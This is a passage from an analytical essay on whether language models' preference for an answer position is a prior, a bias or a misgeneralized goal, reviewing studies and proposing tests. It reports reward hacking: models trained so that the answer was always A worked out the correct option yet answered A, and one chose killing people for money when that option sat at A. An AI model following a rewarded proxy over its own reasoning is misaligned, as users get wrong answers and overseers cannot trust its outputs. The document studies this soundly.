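This could be why PriDe hardly changed the flip rate when Ok and colleagues tested it. Some questions stopped flipping under PriDe and somewhat fewer started, so the net change was small. If PriDe had removed each question's prior exactly, and the rest of the formula held, no question would have flipped.

Another correction they tested was to ask each question in one order and in the reverse order, then multiply the two probabilities that each option received. In a list of four, an option at A moves to D and an option at B moves to C. A preference that declines steadily from A to D therefore cancels out, even if it is much stronger on some questions than on others. This method removed about a third of the flips, whereas PriDe removed almost none.

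The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the preference is specific to the question. Combining two orders can also settle an undecided question for other reasons, and sometimes wrongly. The share of questions on which the models chose the same wrong option in every rotation rose by 6.2 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

The preference can also change with the rest of the prompt. LLaMA-30B tended to avoid C when Zheng and colleagues gave it no solved examples, but favoured C when they gave it five. A defender of the prior view can reply that the prior depends on the context, as expectations often do. That reply is reasonable, but it gives up some of the view's simplicity, because a preference that can differ for every question and prompt explains much less than a single set of numbers for each model.

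It is also hard to know whether removing the letter prior leaves only a belief about the options. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to how common or well known an option is. It treats popularity as a prior, estimates its strength separately for each question, and divides it out to get a "popularity-free belief". What Zheng and colleagues call true belief could therefore contain another bias, which reordering would not reveal because it moves with the option.

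On the evidence so far, a shared prior explains which letters the unstable answers favour much better than it explains why those answers are unstable.

### Preferences without reward

A proxy goal is something that correlated with reward in training. The view that position preferences are priors would therefore be stronger if they could develop without any reward, and they might do so in at least two ways.

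One source of position preferences is the design of the network. Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens, a process called attention. A *causal mask* prevents tokens from attending to later ones. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this mask gives early tokens an advantage that grows with the number of layers.

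A text of three tokens shows why. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to the first two, and the third to all three. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. After one layer, a third of the information in the third token comes from the first. In the next layer, the third token again attends to all three, but the second and third now also carry information from the first. The first token's share therefore rises to 61% after two layers and 79% after three, regardless of what the tokens are. Wu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, this share approaches 100% as layers are added to a simplified network that consists only of attention layers.

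Models also use positional encodings, which mark where tokens are and often make the network attend more to nearby ones, counteracting the effect of the mask. In one simple type, attention falls off with distance at a rate *m*, and after *t* layers the most influential token is about *t*/(*e*^*m* − 1) places back. Adding layers therefore shifts influence towards the beginning of the text, while a stronger encoding shifts it towards recent tokens. With *m* = 0.1, the most influential token is about 285 places back after 30 layers and 570 after 60.

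Wu and colleagues then trained small networks on a lookup task. Each network saw eight labelled items and then a new item that matched at least one of them, and had to give the matching label. The training used the correct labels and no reward, and the relevant match was equally likely to be in any of the eight places. The networks still did better when the match was early. This effect was stronger in networks with more layers, and positional encodings reduced it. Since the training data didn't favour the early places, the preference must have come from the networks' design.

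The mask does not explain every position preference. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* described the work as discovering "the root cause" of a type of bias, but also said that training data can contribute. Some models favour late material. In a test in five languages, researchers placed the passage that answered a question at the beginning, middle or end of a set of passages. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek 7B answered 69.6% of the questions correctly when the passage was first and 75.6% when it was last. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher when the passage was first (80.8%) than when it was last (74.8%). The researchers also counted Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B as favouring late passages, but with the plain prompt each model's scores for first and last were within half a percentage point of each other.

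All these models have a causal mask, so the mask alone can't explain why they differ. Wu and colleagues' theory allows for late preferences, because a positional encoding can outweigh the mask. But then we can't use the theory to predict which position a given model will favor unless we also know about its encoding, depth and training data. And because the theory is about which parts of a text influence the network, it doesn't by itself explain why a model that has read both answers chooses the letter A.

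The second possible source is the training text. A language model learns to predict the next token, so if "Answer: C" is more common than "Answer: D" in that text, it should learn to give C a higher probability, again without any reward. However, Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes from the same family, even though they were trained on the same data. If letter frequencies were the main cause, these models should have had similar favourites. The researchers suspect a complicated interaction between the training data, its order, the model's size and the training settings.

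### An expectation or a fixed tilt?

Even a perfect subtraction would not show which kind of prior a model has. Two judges might both favour Y over X by 2 to 1 on content. The first has an answer prior, meaning it expects the better answer to be at A three times as often as at B. Following Bayes' rule, it multiplies these 3 to 1 odds by the odds from content, so it chooses A at 3 to 2 when X is there and at 6 to 1 when Y is there.

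The second judge has a response bias. It has no expectation about where the better answer is, but something in its output adds ln 3 to the score of the letter A just before it answers. This triples the odds of A, so this judge also chooses A at odds of 3 to 2 and then 6 to 1. PriDe would recover a prior of ln 3 from both judges and correct both perfectly. Only a different kind of test could distinguish the two judges, such as asking which answer is *worse* or telling the judge that the better answer is usually at B.

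The possible sources of the preference give some indirect evidence about whether it is a prior. In Wu and colleagues' first experiment, the right match was equally likely to be in any position, so a network with accurate expectations would have had no reason to favour early positions. The preference they found looks more like a response bias, or better access to early material, than an answer prior. Differences within model families also count somewhat against an answer prior based only on letter frequencies, since models that learn from the same text should form similar expectations.

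But networks can also learn where right answers tend to be. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained networks on sequences in which the item to look up always matched either the first or the last item. Networks with positional encodings became better at both ends than in the middle. Networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour only the beginning, although the match was at the end just as often. The preference for both ends could be an answer prior, because it reflects where the right answers had been. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the networks would lose this preference if the right answers moved elsewhere, as they should be able to if it is an answer prior.

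## The case that position preferences are proxy goals

Wu and colleagues trained networks with the match always at one end of the list, much as the mouse was trained with the cheese always in one corner. The case for proxy goals rests on training histories like these.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the system to learn abilities that still work in a new setting, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it later. Language models easily meet the first condition, and they could meet the second if the correct answers in their training tended to be in one position. Langosco and colleagues also expect systems to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective, and checking whether an option comes first is much easier than checking whether it is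 correct.

This doesn't prove that a model pursues a position. Langosco and colleagues call the conditions necessary but "by no means sufficient", because a system that meets both may still learn the intended goal. None of the studies of ordinary position bias described so far claims that the bias is a goal. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) come closest in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, but their claim concerns models they deliberately trained to prefer the letter A. For ordinary models, the published definitions permit the argument that position bias is a goal.

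### A definition that covers language models

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any system that learns from a score, including one that learns to predict text. They say a model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it is still capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other task. A model is "capable" of a task if it would need little tuning to do the task well, compared with training from scratch. The definition explicitly doesn't require the model to represent a goal or want anything.

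One of their examples involves Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The researchers gave it a prompt with ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, by first asking the user for their values. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user said 6. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

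Gopher learned this from ten examples in a prompt, without any reward. Position preferences can arise the same way. Li and colleagues point out that solved examples can add position bias if their correct answers appear under some letters more often than others. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Turpin and others in which putting every solved example's answer at A lowered accuracy by up to 36%.

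But Gopher's question is weak evidence of a goal, because it also fits an expectation about how such dialogues go (the computer always asks something first) or a heuristic such as "begin with a question". A better example of a goal is Shah and colleagues' agent, which learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulating penalties, even though it could observe them. An agent that only expected its partner to know the right order should have stopped following it.

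Shah and colleagues also wanted their examples to involve a "non-trivial task" that the model performs almost as well as possible. Position bias doesn't fit this requirement well, because always naming the first option is trivial and most biased models don't do it consistently. The judge in the earlier worked example followed the content in 60 of 100 pairs, so if its goal was to choose the first answer, it pursued that goal poorly. One could describe its goal as "choose the first answer when the two are close", but a goal with that condition built in is hard to distinguish from a prior.

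### When the answer is always in the first sentence

In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran a text experiment similar to the coin experiment. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions by marking the start and end of the answer in a passage. From a standard set of 87,599 questions, they kept only the 28,263 whose answer was in the passage's first sentence.

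F1 measures how far the words of a model's marked answer overlap with those of the right one. On new questions with the answer in the first sentence, BERT had an F1 of 85.81. When the answer came later, it scored 12.12. Its overall score was 37.48, while a BERT trained on the same number of questions drawn at random scored 85.06. Two other models failed in the same way.

The preference came from the training data. BERT reads in both directions, with no causal mask, and the same design did well on the random sample. Ko and colleagues trained another version on the same questions with every passage cut to its first sentence, and it scored 81.18 on the full test passages. Apparently, seeing answers only in first sentences did less harm than seeing thousands of later sentences that never contained one.

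Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on questions that any of three shortcuts could solve. A model could look for the answer in the first sentence, look in the sentence that shared the longest run of words with the question, or pick the only phrase of the right type (such as the only date, for a "when" question). The researchers then tested the models on questions where only one of the shortcuts worked. Both models did best where the position shortcut worked, on both datasets and throughout training.

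They also measured how much training each shortcut takes. A model trains on growing portions of the data and predicts the answers in the next portion each time. Its total error, expressed in bits, is lower for shortcuts it learns sooner. On one dataset, BERT needed 6.28 kilobits for position and about 12 for either of the others. On the other dataset, the gap was small (4.65 kilobits for position and 4.94 for matching words), and RoBERTa learned to match words more easily than to use position.

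This supports the idea that position is an easy proxy to learn, at least for finding answers in a passage. (Shinoda and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions, but with shortcuts unrelated to position.) They also found that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the fewer counterexamples the training data needs before models do equally well with and without the shortcut. This fits the goal reading less well, because it suggests that a model may quickly learn to prefer a position and still lose that preference if a modest share of its training examples contradict it.

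BERT may have learned a wrong goal, or it may just have become bad at reading later sentences. Langosco and colleagues say that ability and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from right answers instead of from rewards for its actions. In reinforcement learning, they can treat ability as understanding how the environment works and the goal as what the agent takes the reward to be. The mouse shows its ability as it navigates the maze, wherever it ends up. BERT only marks a phrase, so when it marks a wrong one in the first sentence, we can't tell whether it could have found the right one.

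Ko and colleagues have some evidence that the biased BERT lost an ability, which is different from preferring early positions. To estimate how much information about each word had survived, they compared the word's representation in BERT's last layer with its original representation. In the biased BERT, the similarity was high for the first few words and then fell. This is a rough measure, but it suggests that the model had partly stopped carrying information about the later text.

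### Rewarding a model for the letter A

The experiment by Mishra and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the models write out their working. The researchers turned school maths problems into 1,266 training questions with four options each. In one version of the training, the right answer was always at A, while in the other it was spread over the four letters. They trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at each question and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average.

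The right answer was A every time, so every reward was for a correct answer. But as in CoinRun, a model could get as much reward by following a proxy, always choosing A, as by solving the problem. The test used 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions.

Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time in the test and got about 26% of the questions right, roughly what always choosing A would score. After the unbiased training, it had chosen A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% right to 31% and chose A 94% of the time. The preference grew during the biased training, so it wasn't fully present from the start.

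Many of the models could still do the maths. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B worked out that the difference between two prices was $2, which was option D, and then answered A. The researchers counted answers where the last number in the working was right but the chosen option was wrong. These made up 19% of that model's answers after biased training and none after unbiased training. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the working instead, the figures were 66% and 6%. The judge may be overcounting, since it also found more cases than the numeric check in models with unbiased training, but both measures were much higher after biased training.

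This is the best evidence so far for calling a position preference a misgeneralized goal. The models kept an ability but did not use it for the intended task. Some also passed Shah and colleagues' test of capability. For example, after 200 more steps of training with the correct answers spread across the option letters, Qwen2.5-3B almost never chose the wrong option after reaching the right number.

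The preference could also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average after biased training, compared with 27% after unbiased training. The researchers also asked each model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, but never when it was option B. This was the most extreme case, and most of the larger Qwen and Llama models stayed near 0% even when killing was option A.

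Larger Qwen models also mostly didn't learn to favour A from the biased training on the maths questions, possibly because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when all the attempts at a question earn the same reward. The training would then have little effect on a model that already solves nearly every problem, and much more on a weaker model that sometimes picks A by luck. But this can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B learned to favour A even though it could reach 82% with the unbiased training. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible.

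### What the models had learned

Mishra and colleagues write that their models "pursue" answer position, but they also call the result a shortcut and a position policy. The difference matters for the comparison with CoinRun, where the agent used its skill at jumping over obstacles to get to the end of the level. The language model could still do arithmetic, but it would have printed the letter A just as well without any working. A heuristic ("answer A") explains this at least as well as a goal does.

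The order of training makes a heuristic even more likely. The models first learned to give only a letter, then to give a letter followed by reasoning, and only in the last stage to reason before answering. In the first two stages, the reasoning was absent or came after the letter, so it could not affect the choice. A model could therefore have formed a firm habit of answering A before the last stage began. Models trained to reason first from the beginning might show fewer mismatches between their reasoning and their answers.

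The split does not rule out an answer prior. A model that has just worked out that the answer is D has excellent evidence against A, but a strong enough expectation can outweigh that evidence. Suppose a learner with no initial preference among the letters has seen 1,266 questions, all with the right answer at A. A standard rule for learning from counts adds one to the tally for each letter, so the learner should favour A over D by 1,267 to 1 on the next question. Suppose too that its arithmetic is right nine times in ten and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options. If its working points to D, the evidence favours D over A by 0.9 to 0.033, or 27 to 1. The learner should still choose A, at odds of about 47 to 1. It should trust its working over the pattern only if its arithmetic goes wrong less than once in about 420 questions.

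A model that expected the answer to be at A could write "$2" and then answer A. This reading is much less natural for the question about killing people, where even extensive experience with maths answers shouldn't have so much influence. The model's choice on that question looks more like a response bias, although the prompt did ask the model to put its choice inside a tag named "correct option", which may have made the question look more like a quiz.

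The retraining results are hard to explain by a single state that governs all of a model's choices. In two of three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions after the 200 steps of training on unbiased maths. If the model had one expectation about where answers are, or one goal of choosing A, training that weakened it for maths should have weakened it elsewhere too. The model may have learned several habits, each triggered by a different kind of question, but with only 50 questions per run, the evidence for that is weak.

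Mishra and colleagues also can't tell us whether the models chose by letter or by position, because A was always the first option, in training and in every test. When the researchers swapped the two careers, they moved the texts and left the letters where they were.

### Could ordinary training pay for position?

Nobody trains a commercial model on questions whose answer is always A. The claim that position preferences are proxy goals therefore needs some evidence that ordinary training sometimes rewards choosing an option by its position.

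One possible source of a correlation between position and reward is training on questions written by language models. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) had GPT-4o produce multiple-choice questions from collections of text, and the right answer was at B or C about 80% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put right answers at B, while Gemini models favoured B and C. If developers train a new model on such questions without shuffling the options, position will correlate with reward. With 80% of the answers split evenly between B and C, a model that always chose B would be right 40% of the time, compared with 25% on a balanced set.

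Indirect evidence also suggests that models have learned from fixed orders. When *SATA-BENCH* shuffled its answer options, all three models it tested did worse, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate of fully correct answers fell by 24 points. The paper infers that models learn "positional heuristics" from training data in which the order never changes. That seems possible, but shuffling could also have hurt the models by breaking up an order that made the options easier to compare.

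But a skewed answer key gives a model much less incentive to choose by position than Mishra and colleagues' training did. Always choosing B earns a reward on 40% of the questions, while finding the right answer earns one on all of them. The best policy for a model that is sometimes unsure is to weigh the options and lean towards B when they are close, which is what an answer prior does. So when position only partly predicts the right answer, the reward favours a prior over a goal of choosing B. However, training doesn't always produce the best policy. For example, the mice relied on the corner even when it was an imperfect guide to the cheese.

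The second possible source is the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a *reward model* on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train the language model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, for position bias. They gave each one questions with four lettered options and compared its scores for replies of the form "The answer is B", followed by the option's text. They put the right option at each letter in turn and recorded how often the reward model picked it. In a second test, they listed the options in a sentence without letters and compared the reward models' accuracy when the right option came first with their accuracy when it came last.

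The table gives results for school maths and MMLU in percentage points. The figures are the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions for lettered options, and the gap in accuracy between the first and last positions for unlettered ones.

| Reward model | Lettered, maths | Lettered, MMLU | Unlettered, maths | Unlettered, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
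| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

DeBERTa, which is older and much weaker, favoured the last option. The other four favoured the first option over the last, and their bias was much larger in maths than on MMLU, where Skywork-Llama-8B had almost none.

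Suppose a language model in training gives two replies to a multiple-choice maths question, one naming a wrong option at the top and one naming the right option at the bottom. If the reward model's preference for the top is large enough, the wrong reply gets the higher score, and training makes replies like it more likely. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models could teach position preferences in this way, but they didn't train any language models to test this. They also note that developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions. Ordinary conversation often has no list of options, so a language model would have few chances to earn the extra reward.

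If a language model did learn a position preference in this way, it would not quite be a case of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues reserve that term for systems that score poorly on the reward they were trained with because they pursue a different goal. A language model that chose the first option because the reward model had rewarded that choice would still score well. The fault would lie in the reward, which encouraged the model to choose by position even though its designers never intended that.

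### What a training history leaves open

Ko and colleagues prevented most of the bias by treating it as a prior. While training BERT on the skewed questions, they multiplied its probability for each word by a factor that favoured the first sentence, and trained it on the product. Since this factor already accounted for where the answers were, learning the same pattern would have done little to improve BERT's training results. They removed the factor for testing. BERT's overall F1 rose from 37.48 to 81.64, and its score on questions with the answer after the first sentence rose from 12.12 to 79.79.

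The strength of the factor made a big difference. In the simplest version, the factor made words in the first sentence only 2.7 times as likely, and overall F1 was 42.24. In the successful version, BERT could adjust the strength for each passage. The average setting corresponds to a factor of about 1,700, which is closer to the truth for a dataset in which later sentences never contain the answer.

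Ko and colleagues' correction represents position as a separate factor, and its success fits the view that position preferences are priors. But they prevented the preference from forming rather than removing it from a model that already had it, so we can't tell from their success what the uncorrected BERT had learned. Langosco and colleagues similarly prevented most of the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of the levels, and nobody takes this to show that the original agent had only a prior.

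A correlation in training can produce a goal, an expectation or a habit, so the training history alone doesn't show which one a model has learned. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) creates such a correlation on purpose. It trains agents by reinforcement learning on 500 questions that usually call for a web search and 500 maths problems that usually call for running code, and adds an irrelevant cue to all the questions of one kind. An agent may then learn what the paper describes as a shortcut from the cue straight to the tool. Although the agent gets rewards throughout training, we can explain this shortcut without supposing that the agent wants to search the web.

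The training history of ordinary models is weaker evidence still, since it's mostly unknown. Researchers have shown that skewed questions and biased reward models exist, but not that a particular model's favourite letter matches the letter its training rewarded. Zheng and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same data can have different favourites suggests that the match would often be poor. Langosco and colleagues' account allows for such differences, because the outcome depends on what each model learns easily as well as on the data. But the more the outcome depends on the model, the less anyone can infer from its training history alone.

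## Why choice counts cannot separate a prior from a goal, and which tests can

With enough questions, a swap test can measure a model's lean towards A as precisely as needed, even if the researcher knows nothing about the model's training. But the test can't show whether the model expects the right answer to be at A or prefers A itself, because either could lead to the same choice on every question.

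### One tilt, two explanations

Take the judge from the earlier examples, which favours Y over X by 2 to 1 on content and has an answer prior that favours A by 3 to 1. Its choices follow this formula:

log-odds of A = log-odds from content + ln 3

As before, it picks A at odds of 3 to 2 when X is there and 6 to 1 when Y is there.

Now imagine a second judge that expects nothing about position but likes A to be chosen. It gives each option a value and picks by *softmax*, a common rule that makes an option's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. The value is the logarithm of the option's probability on content, plus a bonus of ln 3, or about 1.1, if the option is at A. Under softmax, the log-odds between two options are the difference between their values:

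log-odds of A = value of A − value of B = log-odds from content + 1.1

The two formulas are the same, so the second judge also picks A at 3 to 2 and 6 to 1.

A prior and a goal can produce the same choices even without the randomness in softmax. Suppose a judge always takes the option it values most, and that it values a right answer at 1 point and choosing A at an extra half point. Let *p* be the probability, based on content alone, that the better answer is at A. Choosing A is then worth *p* + 0.5 and choosing B is worth 1 − *p*, so the judge chooses A whenever *p* is above 25%. A judge with a 3-to-1 prior favoring A and no randomness makes the same choices, because its prior exactly cancels the 1-to-3 odds at *p* = 25%.

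With four options, a fixed bonus of half a point no longer matches a prior exactly, because the bonus adds to a probability and the prior multiplies it. But slightly different values do match. If a right answer at A is worth three times as much to the judge as a right answer elsewhere, the expected worth of choosing A triples, just as it would if the judge thought A three times as likely. Those values would be odd, but the judge's choices can't rule them out.

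### Beliefs, bets and rewards

Decision theorists have long known a version of this problem, because they often infer what people believe from how they bet. If someone would rather win $100 on rain than on sunshine, they presumably think rain is more likely, provided $100 is worth as much to them on a rainy day as on a sunny one. If the money's value to them depends on the weather, they have *state-dependent utility*, and inferring their beliefs from their bets can give the wrong answer.

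*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) describes a political expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that money would mean nothing to her afterwards. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and anyone who follows her bets will back the wrong candidate.

In another of his cases, Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, but money would be worth half as much to him without her. He will then bet exactly like someone who thinks she has a two-thirds chance of surviving. His bets are consistent, so an observer couldn't tell from them that he believes the odds are even.

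Sometimes an observer can tell from the bets alone not to read them as beliefs. In one of Baccelli's versions, Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so that *x* dollars would be worth only √*x* to him. With a prize of $100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and includes her survival (expected value 10) than on her death, which has a 50% chance (expected value 5). With a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). He seems to change his mind about which event is more likely when only the prize has changed. A constant 3-to-1 lean towards A has no such reversal to alert an observer.

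Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs information about preferences that choices alone don't provide. Economists prefer bets to asking people what they believe, partly because they want the beliefs that people act on. The same worry applies to asking a language model where it expects the right answer to be, because the process that produces its reply may not be the one that picks A.

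In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result. They studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and accounts for all the agent's mistakes. If the planner can be anything, every behaviour is compatible with every reward function, because some planner will produce that behaviour whatever the agent wants.

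A judge that always answers A could work in any of these ways. Its planner might answer A regardless of the reward, which would be a response bias. The planner might instead choose whichever action earns the most, with a reward for answering A, which would be a goal. Or it might choose whichever action earns the least, with a penalty for answering A, in which case the judge would have a goal of avoiding A but always act against it.

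Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the last one, absurd as it seems, because reversing both the planner and the reward makes the description hardly any longer. More generally, a planner and a reward that together produce some behaviour must contain at least enough information to describe that behaviour. The degenerate pairs add almost nothing to this minimum, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. This depends on using a reasonable programming language to measure simplicity. They also argue, but don't prove, that a *sensible* account of a human's wants and mistakes is more complex. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which we can't get from observation.

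### Why a single answer defeats the agents-and-devices test

The original agents-and-devices test, from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), compares how well a mixture of goals (the agents) and a mixture of fixed rules (the devices) explain a path through a grid. It starts with even odds between the two mixtures, and it works because a long path gives the two explanations many chances to differ. When a simulated object ran in circles for 25 steps, the negative log-probability (lower is a better fit) was 18.0 under the devices and 37.5 under the agents, so the object counted as a device. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the figures were 83.5 and 72.0, so it counted as an agent despite the detours.

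A one-letter answer gives the test nothing to work with. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that a model gives answer *a* to some prompt, and define the reward for that answer as ln *P*(*a*). A softmax agent with this reward gives answer *a* with probability

*e*^(ln *P*(*a*)) / (sum of the same expression over all answers) = *P*(*a*)

because the probabilities add up to 1. Any model, even one that picks letters at random, therefore behaves exactly like an agent that seeks some reward. (Orseau and colleagues' own agents take the best action with a fixed probability instead of using softmax, but in a single choice a device can match that too.)

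If every device has a matching agent, the data can't distinguish them, and the verdict depends on how much weight the analyst gave each candidate beforehand. Suppose an analyst lists four devices and ten goals, giving the two lists equal weight and dividing it equally within each. Only one device and one goal fit the model's choices, and they fit equally well. The probability that the model is an agent is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25), or 29%. If the analyst adds six devices that don't fit the choices, the probability rises to 50%, although the model's choices are the same. Orseau and colleagues accept that their verdicts are relative to the observer, and warn that with some choices of weights everything may look like an agent.

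A system that answers in one step can still have a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It can play well without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights. They contrast this with a thermostat, for which the rule "heat when it's cold" is as short as the goal "keep the room at the set temperature".

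A judge that leans towards A is more like the thermostat than the Go network, because it can get A chosen by printing the same letter every time, while the Go network has to make different moves on different boards to win. So the difficulty arises more because the same response always works than because the judge acts in a single step. To test whether the goal explanation does better, researchers need situations in which expecting A, liking A and being tilted towards A lead to different actions.

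### Three tests

The table shows what each reading predicts in three such situations. The percentages are for the judge with the 3-to-1 lean, averaged over both orders of X and Y. Every reading predicts that this judge picks A 73% of the time in an ordinary comparison.

| Test | Answer prior | Response bias | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the wrong or worse option | Turns away from A (27%) | Stays with A (73%) | Stays with A (73%) |
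| Give credible evidence that the order is random | Lean fades (50%) | Stays with A (73%) | Stays with A (73%) |
| Put an obstacle in front of A that takes new actions to remove | Removes it while the answer seems to be at A | Does not remove it | Removes it |

**Asking the judge for the worse answer** reverses the lean towards A if it comes from an answer prior, but not if it comes from a response bias or a goal of getting A selected. A judge with the answer prior thinks A is better at odds of 3 to 2 when X is at A, and 6 to 1 when Y is at A. It therefore picks A as the worse answer at odds of 2 to 3 and 1 to 6. A response bias or a goal of getting A selected adds ln 3 to the log odds of picking A under either question, so only the effect of the content reverses.

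The predicted behavior depends on exactly what the goal is. If the judge's goal is for the first-listed answer to win, it will avoid choosing A when asked which answer is worse, just as a judge with a prior would. Evidence that the order is random can then distinguish this goal from a prior.

**Evidence of a random order.** Suppose a judge with the answer prior is told that a program put each pair in random order. If it treats this as certain, it should judge by content alone and pick A half the time. If it gives the claim a probability of 0.8, its probability that the better answer is at A should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, which leaves a small lean toward A. A judge that has picking A as a goal has no reason to lean toward A less when told this.

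This test separates beliefs from values, unlike counting choices, because it changes only what the judge has reason to believe. It works even for the judge that cares three times as much about being right at A, since that judge keeps its lean. But a lean that stays could also mean that the model didn't believe or understand the information. To check this, researchers can give the model questions it can't answer, tell it that most of the correct answers are at B, and see whether it moves to B. A lean that fades is also ambiguous if the prompt asks the model to be fair, because the model might be following that instruction.

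**Locking option A.** Neither of these tests separates a response bias from a goal of getting A selected. To do that, researchers have to block the usual response. For example, they could lock option A on a form so that the model can submit it only after finding and running an unlock command, which lowers its score. A bias that affects the letter only when the model is about to answer gives it no reason to look for the command, whereas a goal of getting A selected does, and should also lead the model to use a different command when the lock changes.

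Psychologists use a related idea to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. They make an outcome less valuable and see whether the action continues. For example, they feed an animal until it no longer wants the food that a lever delivers, then see whether it still presses the lever. An action chosen for its outcome should become rarer, while a habit should persist for a while. An obstacle instead leaves the outcome unchanged and makes the habitual action useless.

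A model with an answer prior might also unlock A, because it expects the right answer to be there. Suppose it can't tell from the content which of four options is right, but considers A three times as likely as each of the others. A then has a probability of one half and the others one sixth each. Unlocking A raises the model's chance of being right from one sixth to one half, so it should accept any loss smaller than a third of the value of a right answer. If it learns that the order is random, each option has a probability of one quarter and unlocking A gains it nothing. A model with a goal of choosing A should still accept a loss to unlock it. The most informative experiment would therefore give some models the obstacle alone and others the obstacle with credible evidence that the order is random.

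The combination matters because being able to act on an outcome doesn't by itself show why someone acts. Baccelli (2019) studied people who can influence the events they bet on, and found that even this influence is not enough, in general, to separate their beliefs from state-dependent utility. Researchers should also lock the other positions in turn, because some models may unlock anything they come across. Only a greater willingness to unlock A would be evidence of a position preference.

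### What giving up A does not show

A simpler test, in which the other option is so clearly better that the judge gives up A, would show that the lean is limited but wouldn't refute a weak goal. The judge that values A at half a point gives it up whenever the chance that the better answer is at A falls below 25%. Similarly, someone who prefers window seats may still take an aisle seat to save $200.

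A strong prior can also be mistaken for a goal. A model that keeps choosing A against strong evidence may have a very strong prior, like the learner that had seen 1,266 right answers at A and followed that pattern instead of its own arithmetic. The strength of a preference is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a prior or a goal.

Heuristics have no column in the table because a rule can be written to match any of the others. The rule "say A" behaves like a response bias, and "say A, unless the question asks for the worse answer" would look like a prior in the first test. But every new situation requires another exception, so a rule that covered many different locks would have to be long, while a goal covers them all with one short description.

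Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's result undermines these tests too. A suitably perverse planner could turn any reward into any pattern in the table, and they point out that observing an agent in many different tasks doesn't necessarily help. The tests depend on what they call normative assumptions: that the model understands the question, that it roughly acts on its expectations and values, and that information about the order affects its expectations and not its values. These assumptions seem reasonable for a capable model, and the checks described above can test some of them.

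Orseau and colleagues raise a related point. If devices can be arbitrary programs, one of them takes a goal and works out how to reach it, so the description of an agent as a device is never much longer than its description as an agent. But such a program represents an outcome and finds actions that lead to it, which is what this discussion means by a goal. The distinction depends on whether the program works that way internally or is just a list of responses, whatever we call it.

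### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

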